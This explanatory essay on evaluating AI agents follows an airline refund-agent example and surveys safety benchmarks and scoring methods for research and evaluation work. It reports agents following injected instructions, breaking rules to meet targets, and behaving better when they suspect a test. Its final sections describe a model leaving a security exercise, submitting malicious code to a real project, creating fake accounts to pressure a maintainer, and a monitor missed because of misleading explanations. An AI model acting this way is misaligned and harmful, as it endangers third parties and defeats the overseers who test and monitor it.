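The costs below are for the airline's 500 trials and exclude the $18,000 task review. They also exclude the $1,000 for running the agent, except where the table mentions running costs. The final-response figure assumes the judge reads 2,000 tokens per trial.

| Method | Cost | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-response evaluation by an LLM judge | About $3 | Unclear or incomplete replies | Refunds that the agent announced but never made |
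| Outcome evaluation by code | Almost nothing once someone has written the checks | Missing or incorrect changes to the database | Late identity checks, shortcuts and misleading replies |
| Stepwise evaluation by an LLM judge | $4,650, or about $735 with caching | The call that went wrong | Missing steps and problems that only appear across several calls |
| Comparison with a reference trajectory | Almost nothing once someone has written the reference | Missing calls and calls in the wrong order | The value of good paths that the author didn't expect |
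| Trajectory evaluation by an LLM judge | $300 | Omissions, repetition and unsupported decisions | Database errors that no tool result reveals |
| Trajectory evaluation with shortened transcripts | About $19 | Many failures and their approximate location | Details lost in shortening |
| Separate tests of planning, tools and memory | Usually low, because many tests need only a few model calls | A weakness in one ability | Whether the agent uses its abilities well together |
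| Five trials per task instead of one | $800 in extra running costs | Inconsistent results | Faults that the grader can't recognise |
| Paired comparison of two versions | $1,000 to run the second version | Tasks that each version gains or loses | Which change in the new version was responsible |
| Experiment with real customers | Weeks or months, and some risk to customers | Effects on satisfaction, repeat calls and completed refunds | Small improvements and rare errors, unless the trial is very large |
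| Expert review of 50 transcripts | $3,000 | Problems that nobody thought to write a check for | Anything that happens only in the other 450 |

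## Scoring safety within an agent's run

Suppose an expert reading 50 of the airline's transcripts finds that the agent gave one customer another passenger's address. Nobody had written a check for that. To score the other 450 runs for such harms, the airline has to decide what counts as unsafe and how much unsafe behavior should affect the score.

### What can go wrong

An agent can cause harm by obeying a harmful request, following hostile instructions in something it reads, breaking a rule, or doing damage during a legitimate task:

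| Kind of harm | Airline example |
|---|---|
| Obeying a harmful request | A fraudster asks the agent to cancel a stranger's flight and refund a new card, and it does |
| Following hostile content | Someone has hidden an instruction in a booking's notes, and the agent obeys it by emailing out a passenger list |
| Breaking a rule | The agent opens the booking before verifying the customer's identity |
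| Doing damage during a legitimate task | The agent cancels the wrong passenger's flight, notices, and restores it |

Researchers call an attack through hidden instructions "prompt injection". Both attacks usually leave a trace, such as a payment to an unfamiliar card or a message in the outbox, so a grader that checks for such traces can find them afterwards.

An agent can break a rule or cause accidental damage and still leave the database correct. For example, it might check identity later than the rules require, or cancel a flight by mistake and then restore it. In the second case, the flight is active again, but the passenger has received an email saying that the trip is cancelled.

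Harm of this sort can occur without an attacker. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), which tested seven models, found that ordinary requests with an easy but unsafe solution accounted for a large share of unsafe behaviour. For instance, if a customer can't remember a booking reference, the agent might open strangers' bookings until it finds the right one. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) looked for data leaks in 12 realistic tasks with no attacker. Their list of risks includes ignoring who will read a message and sharing more data than the task requires.

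### Refusal rate and violation rate

The refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that an agent declines, depends on what counts as declining. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) uses a judge to check every message for a refusal, because agents sometimes refuse only after calling several tools. An airline agent could therefore count as having refused even if it cancelled a stranger's flight before declining to pay the fraudster.

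*BLINDSPOT* (2026) reports refusals of legitimate requests alongside correct refusals and unsafe completions, so that an agent can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

The violation rate is the share of runs in which an agent breaks a rule, but some evaluators count all runs and others count only those in which the agent acted. If an agent acts on 40 of 100 requests and breaks a rule in eight of them, its violation rate is 8% by the first method and 20% by the second. Counting all runs makes an agent that often does nothing look safer.

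*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate computers. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol took a harmful action in only 0.2% of the runs where one was possible, but it ran out of steps in 94.7% of them, usually while stuck in a loop. At low effort, it caused harm in 3.6% and ran out of steps far less often. The lower harm rate at high effort is therefore poor evidence that more reasoning made the model safer.

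### Completion under policy

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, combine success and safety in a measure called completion under policy, or CuP. If $C_t$ is 1 when the agent completes task $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $V_t$ is the number of rules it breaks, then over $T$ tasks

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t \times \mathbf{1}[V_t = 0]$$

The airline agent scores 0 if it issues the right refund but opens the booking too early. It also scores 0 if it refuses to help, so CuP penalises excessive caution as well as recklessness.

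The benchmark attaches 3,057 policies to 375 tasks in software for managing code, an online shop and customer records. Among other things, the policies require the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, stay in the areas it has permission to use, and not invent data. Many of the checks use the trajectory. For example, a deleted record looks the same whether or not the agent asked permission, so code searches the agent's messages for the request.

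Levy and colleagues tested three agents:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed under policy | Share of completions that broke no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

WebVoyager appears to follow the policies best, which Levy and colleagues attribute to weakness, because it seldom gets far enough for the policies to apply. The scoring is also lenient for all three agents, since a task counts if any of three attempts succeeds. When every attempt had to succeed without a violation, Agent Workflow Memory's score fell from 20% to 5%. All three agents used GPT-4o, so newer agents may do much better.

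CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more. Most of this drop could arise simply because more policies give agents more chances to break one, though Levy and colleagues take it as evidence that agents can't cope with several constraints at once. The average completion rate was 24.3% and hardly changed with the number of policies, so agents followed a single policy in about three-quarters of the tasks they completed. If they followed each of five policies that often, and independently, they would follow all five in 24% of completed tasks, and CuP would be about 6%.

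### Gate, penalty or separate score

Suppose two versions of the airline's agent each handle 80 of 100 refund requests correctly. Version A is cheaper, so the airline would choose it on success and cost alone. The transcripts show more:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refunds | 80 | 80 |
| Cost per request | $1.20 | $1.50 |
| Correct refunds with a late identity check | 24 | 4 |
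| Completion under policy | 56% | 76% |
| Failed runs that refunded a stranger's card | 0 | 10 |

Version B moves ahead by 20 points once violations count. But the last row doesn't affect CuP, because those runs had already scored 0 for failing. Version A handed all 20 of its failed requests to staff, whereas Version B gave money away in half of its failures.

Kapoor and colleagues make the same complaint about web benchmarks, which give a score of zero to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. When they searched the logs of their τ-bench airline runs, they found agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 paying for flights with the wrong payment method. In one case, the agent couldn't reverse the payment. In another, it charged $2,010 to a customer with a budget of $1,000. These cases come from the harness that contained leaked test examples, so they show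 that capable models make such mistakes but not how often.

CuP treats safety as a gate that a run must pass to earn any credit. This suits rules that the airline would never trade for better service, such as not giving a stranger someone's home address. A gate is also simple to apply, because nobody has to decide how many prompt refunds would offset a privacy breach. However, it penalizes a trivial breach as heavily as a disastrous one.

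A penalty can reflect severity. If an agent loses one point for a late identity check and $w$ points for a refund to a stranger, Version A scores $80 - 24 = 56$ and Version B scores $80 - 4 - 10w$. Version A leads when $w > 2$, which reverses the ranking by CuP. The airline would surely set $w$ higher, but other weights are harder to defend, and an agent can still make up for a serious breach by completing enough easy tasks.

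The case for scoring safety separately is that task success is a poor predictor of safety. In *AcademiClaw* (2026), which tested six models on tasks set by students, the correlation between task score and safety score was below 0.29 for every model. A separate safety score can still hide a problem if it averages different kinds of harm. Qwen3.5, for example, scored 80.8 out of 100 for safety overall but only 34.4 for staying within its permitted workspace.

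With a separate safety score, the airline still has to decide how much safety matters when it chooses an agent. It could publish success, abstentions and violations by severity side by side, and reject any version that commits an act on a short list of unacceptable ones. It should check failed runs for those acts too.

### ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents get an ordinary job right but do it unsafely. Its 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. In most tasks, the agent starts with a collection of files, typically about 190, some of them outdated or contradictory. An LLM judge grades 90 of the tasks against 721 criteria. Of these, 381 are safety criteria, which require the agent to avoid a harmful or prohibited step. Code grades the other ten tasks. A run passes only if it meets every criterion.

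The OpenClaw Foundation, a nonprofit whose harness is one of the five tested, released ShellBench on 24 November 2026 (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). The first results covered 53,100 runs by 12 models. Of the 26,151 runs that met the correctness requirements, 2,589 (9.9%) failed on safety, according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026).

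A December revision expanded the study to 84,600 runs by 19 models, with similar results:

| | Runs | Failed a safety criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Met every correctness criterion | 40,871 | 4,560 (11.2%) |
| Did not | 43,729 | 9,870 (22.6%) |

Requiring safety as well as correctness lowers the overall success rate from 48.3% to 42.9%. But more than two-thirds of the runs with safety failures also failed on correctness, so an evaluator who checked only correct runs for safety would miss most of the unsafe ones.

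Some of these failures could have been costly. In one task, the agent had to reconcile freight invoices. In the November results, 214 of 531 runs failed a safety requirement about payment. According to EconoTimes, the failures included recommending that the same invoice be paid twice, that an inflated amount be paid, or that a payment be made outside the proper billing period.

Other failures are omissions. In the December results, 646 of 846 runs failed a criterion requiring the agent's plan for the day to account for a child's school pickup. An agent could fail it by not mentioning the pickup. Koc and colleagues didn't rate the severity of failures, so the 11.2% doesn't measure the share of correct runs that would have caused serious harm.

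The judge's safety verdicts are also uncertain. Human annotators agreed with 81 of the 84 safety passes they checked but only 10 of the 17 failures, so many reported failures may be false alarms. However, the judge gives far more passes than failures, so even a small share of mistaken passes could hide many violations. These samples are too small to show whether the true failure rate is higher or lower than 11.2%.

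### EconSafeBench

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tests whether agents break rules to meet a business target. Its benchmark, EconSafeBench, has 828 cases in which an agent manages investments, quotes market prices, gives financial advice, hires workers or runs a sales platform. The agent can break a numerical limit, deceive someone, discriminate, or misuse private data. Code checks most actions against a limit, and an LLM judges three types of violation that depend on wording.

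The cases put pressure on the agent in three ways. It may have only a performance target, or the user may ask it to break the rule, or someone else, such as a manager, may press it to do so. The underlying decision and the rule stay the same. Across eight models, the overall violation rate ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. These rates exclude cases where the agent took no action. Five of the models show how the source of pressure mattered:

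| Model | Target only | User asks | Someone else presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10.1% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8% | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| o3-mini | 18.0% | 34.4% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 43.1% | 48.1% |

Most models broke more rules when asked to, but every model broke some when given only a target to meet. The most striking results involved a limit on how much of a portfolio the agent could put into one investment. No model exceeded the limit when the user asked outright, but two did in more than 90% of cases when given only a target for returns. Both would have scored perfectly on a refusal test of that rule.

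An overall rate can also hide a specific weakness. GLM-5 had the lowest overall rate and never discriminated, but it misused private data in 41.7% of the privacy cases, more than any other model.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods with memory, raising the target every ten periods. In the investment test, all eight models obeyed the limit for the first ten periods. The average violation rate then rose to 87.5%. In the hiring test, the final target was a wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five models paid the illegal wage at least sometimes, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did. Matched runs with a fixed target had no violations in either test.

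Ling and colleagues conclude that sustained pressure causes violations. Their comparison shows that the higher target caused them, but not that the length of the run mattered. Violations began when no legal action could meet the target, so an agent given an impossible target from the start might break the rule at once. The airline could test for this by telling its agent to resolve 95% of refund requests when only 80% of the fares qualify.

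### How AgentHarm and Agent-SafetyBench differ

In AgentHarm, the user is openly malicious, so completing the task is the bad outcome. The benchmark has 110 basic tasks, or 440 counting variants, in 11 categories that include fraud and harassment. In one task, the user asks the agent to order a fake passport. The tools are harmless imitations. Code checks whether the agent called them in the right order and wrote to the right address, and an LLM judge answers only narrow questions, such as whether the email requests a passport. The harm score runs from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and a higher score is worse.

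A low harm score can mean that the agent refused the task or that it was unable to do it. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart to each task, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, to separate the two. An agent that completes the counterpart but not the original probably could have done the harmful task but refused.

*Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider mix of harmful requests, hostile content and ordinary tasks. It has 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments, some with tools that don't exist yet, such as one for cloning minds. In one case, a user asks for the current infection rate and a tool returns a false figure of 50%. The agent has another tool that would reveal the error, and the run is unsafe if the agent repeats the figure without checking. A specially trained model classifies each run as safe or unsafe from its full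 record.

The published results for both benchmarks are from 2024. Many leading models carried out a large number of AgentHarm's malicious tasks even when no one tried to bypass their safety training. On Agent-SafetyBench, none of the 16 agents tested scored above 60% for safety. Those agents used models such as Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, so their scores are a poor guide to how safe agents built on current models are.

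An agent that refused every request would get an ideal score on AgentHarm and fail every task on ShellBench. An airline agent could refuse every fraudster and still open honest customers' bookings too early.

### Where each harm is visible

Some harms are easy to find in the final database, while others require the grader to see what the agent did along the way:

| Harm | Where a grader can find it |
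|---|---|
| Refund of the wrong amount or to the wrong card | Final database |
| Wrong booking cancelled and not restored | Final database, if the grader compares all of it |
| Passenger's details sent to an outsider | Outgoing messages |
| Fee or restriction left out of the reply | The reply, compared with the tool results |
| Identity verified late, or a booking cancelled without consent | Order of the steps in the trajectory |
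| Wrong booking cancelled and then restored | Trajectory |
| Private records opened without need | Tool calls in the trajectory |
| Doubtful information passed on without a check | Trajectory, together with a list of the tools the agent could have used |

The way the airline builds its environment partly determines which of these harms can be detected without a judge reading the transcript. If the simulated booking system logs every email and every record the agent opens, code can detect several of them from the final state.

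Even a full transcript may not show discrimination. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, a hiring agent recommends a lower salary for a woman than for a man with an otherwise identical profile. Either salary might look reasonable on its own. To test for this, the airline would have to send the same refund request under different names and compare how often the agent makes an exception.

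## Whether safety is neglected in agent evaluation

Yehudai and colleagues argue that safety and policy compliance get too little attention in current benchmarks. Their criticism applies to ordinary capability benchmarks and developers' testing tools, most of which leave safety out of the score. An airline that chose its agent from a public leaderboard, for example, would rarely learn how often the agent opened bookings too early or paid the wrong person. The much stronger claim that hardly anyone tests agents for safety is false.

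### How many tests include safety

Yehudai and colleagues compared eight representative benchmarks and recorded whether each explicitly includes safety constraints. Only τ-bench does. The other seven are SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, Mind2Web, WebArena, PaperBench, AppWorld and GAIA.

The count of one in eight is rough because some benchmarks could be classified either way. τ-bench counts as a "yes", although an agent can break its policy and still pass. AppWorld tests for unintended changes but counts as a "no".

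The survey also concludes that most evaluation frameworks lack built-in support for checking safety and policy compliance, but it doesn't say how many, and its comparison of eight platforms has no column for safety. Most of these platforms let developers write their own metrics, so the airline could add an identity check if someone thought to include one.

Research on security agents, which find software flaws or respond to attacks, has a similar gap. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers and concluded that the field has built agents that can act, but not yet ones with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. Of the papers, 32% reported cost and 3% reported safety overhead. The 3% doesn't measure how many papers tested safety, since a paper can do that without reporting the overhead.

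The broadest counts cover agent products. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information, as of the end of 2025, on 30 widely used agents. They found none for 135 of the 240 entries (56%) on safety, evaluation and social impact, compared with 92 of the 1,110 entries (8%) on all other subjects, such as pricing and technical design. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had also found ample information on what agents could do and little on safety in an earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index*.

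| Public information | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card (a report on tests and risks) for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |

The Index has capability results for nine agents and safety results for five, a smaller gap than one would expect from the complaint that safety is neglected. Most developers published neither. The Index also can't show how much testing developers do privately, and it excludes tests of the underlying models by design, so an agent built on a thoroughly tested model could still have empty entries.

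### The growth of safety testing

Since 2024, researchers have released many agent safety benchmarks, including AgentHarm, ST-WebAgentBench and ShellBench, which scores safety and correctness together. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the largest, with 1,600 test cases in 124 risk categories. Its system, VERA, uses language models to collect risks, attack methods and settings from published research, then combines them into test cases. Each case includes a harm, a prepared starting state, and code that checks whether the harm occurred.

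VERA's attacks succeeded 93.9% of the time on average when the attacker controlled the user's messages and could also alter what some tools returned. Few real attackers would have that much control, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents cause harm in everyday use.

Developers and public bodies also run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and the Singapore and Korean institutes have tested agents for data leaks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, assessing the risks from agents used inside those companies.

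### Whether separate tests make up for the gap

There are good reasons to test some kinds of safety separately. A benchmark of ordinary refund requests contains no fraud attempts, and adding enough of them to test resistance to fraud would make it a poor measure of everyday service. Designing attacks also requires specialists who keep up with new methods.

Separate safety tests are much less useful for detecting harm done during ordinary work. An airline's agent that refuses every fraudster may still break rules when it serves honest customers, so the airline has to check safety in the same runs that it scores for success.

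A separate safety score may not describe the complete agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that few published safety evaluations test the agent with its tools and memory, rather than just the base model. A model that keeps data private in a conversation could still leak it once connected to a customer database and an email tool.

Many capability benchmarks could include some safety checks at little extra cost, because they already record what the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, found wrong payments in the logs of runs they had already paid for. Yehudai and colleagues propose "guardrail" metrics that would penalise an agent for reaching its goal by a forbidden route, such as deleting a company's live database. Checks like these on ordinary runs would complement attack testing but couldn't replace it.

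### Why the gap persists

One explanation is that serious harms are rare, so small tests usually miss them. An evaluator would need roughly 3,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that an agent causes a disaster less than once in 1,000 runs. But even a small test can catch ordinary rule-breaking, which is more common. Two of the three agents in the ST-WebAgentBench study broke a rule in about 40% of the tasks they completed.

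Harm can also be hard to check. Feng and colleagues criticise most existing tests for treating an unsafe request, an attempted action or a stated intention as actual harm. An agent that tries to email a passenger list and gets an error has leaked nothing, though an evaluator may still want to record the attempt. They also note that tests often tie the risk, the environment and the checking code together, so covering a new tool means rewriting several parts. Broad safety benchmarks therefore take a lot of work to build, but that's no reason to leave out simple checks, such as comparing the order of two tool calls.

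Rules also differ between organisations. One airline may forbid staff to open a booking before verifying identity, while another may allow it. Benchmarks can solve this by including the policy in the task, as τ-bench and ST-WebAgentBench do. The problem is harder for companies that sell tools for building agents. As Staufer and colleagues explain, the seller can't foresee every use, and the business that deploys the agent can't inspect the underlying model. Each may expect the other to do the testing. That could explain why platforms have so few built-in safety checks, but it doesn't explain why benchmarks with fixed tasks lack them.

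The remaining explanation is that leaderboards reward success. Developers gain attention when their agents solve more tasks, and a benchmark that deducts marks for violations makes every agent look worse. Staufer and colleagues suspect a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general safety principles but only selected evidence. This seems to me a plausible reason why even checks that take few resources are missing, but the counts show only what developers published, not why.

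### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Even a company that tests thoroughly for safety may be unable to show that its agents are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July.

METR assessed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public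 version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument that relies on a model's limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable. METR calls the review "relatively lightweight", and it draws only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

### When a model suspects a test

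Anthropic's risk report lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model is tested in 100 runs, raises this possibility in 96 of them, and causes no harm in any. Only the other four runs show how it behaves when the possibility doesn't come up. If it caused harm in half of such runs, it would still have a 6% chance of causing none in those four. With 1,000 runs at the same rate, 40 would be informative, and finding no harm in them would still be compatible with a harm rate of about 7%.

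This is a worst case because it assumes the other 96% of runs reveal nothing. A model can consider a possibility without believing it, and might behave well either way. The important question is how much the suspicion changes its behavior.

A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when told it is being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, both with and without an opening line describing it as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one artificial task, but the method is simple enough for other evaluators to copy.

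Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored the findings. The judge linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, these percentages don't show whether the choices became safer or by how much.

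### The July 2026 incident

More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise, but realism can be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. The model also ran without the safeguards that normally limit its use for hacking.

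In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI then investigated how general the problem was. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built 100 simulated security exercises in which an agent could attack an uninvolved third party, and ran eight models on them:

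| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
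| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because most of its runs reached the limit on how much text it could process.

The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

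Suspicion can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack in the belief that nobody will get hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking such behaviour seriously, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while calling that person simulated.

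Their replays of the original incident also show why asking a model about its behaviour is a poor substitute for running it. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. But when it continued the task with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in every run. Even with a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

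### Sealing the test environment

These replays used simulated tool results and no internet connection, so the attacks couldn't reach anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should design every test assuming that the agent may try to leave it. That means blocking routes to the outside and monitoring the agent while it runs. AISI no longer enables internet access by default. For the airline, the equivalent precaution is to keep its simulated refund tool disconnected from the real payment system, whatever the agent's instructions say.

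An evaluator can also wrongly believe that an environment is sealed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The instructions in those exercises stated that Claude had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed some runs with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident. It later scanned about 481 million and found no further cases as serious.

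Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: biased reasoning that justified what they were already doing, and a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The biased reasoning also makes monitoring harder. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed one of the incidents because the model's explanation made its actions look legitimate. A monitor that checks where the agent's network traffic goes doesn't rely on the model's explanation.
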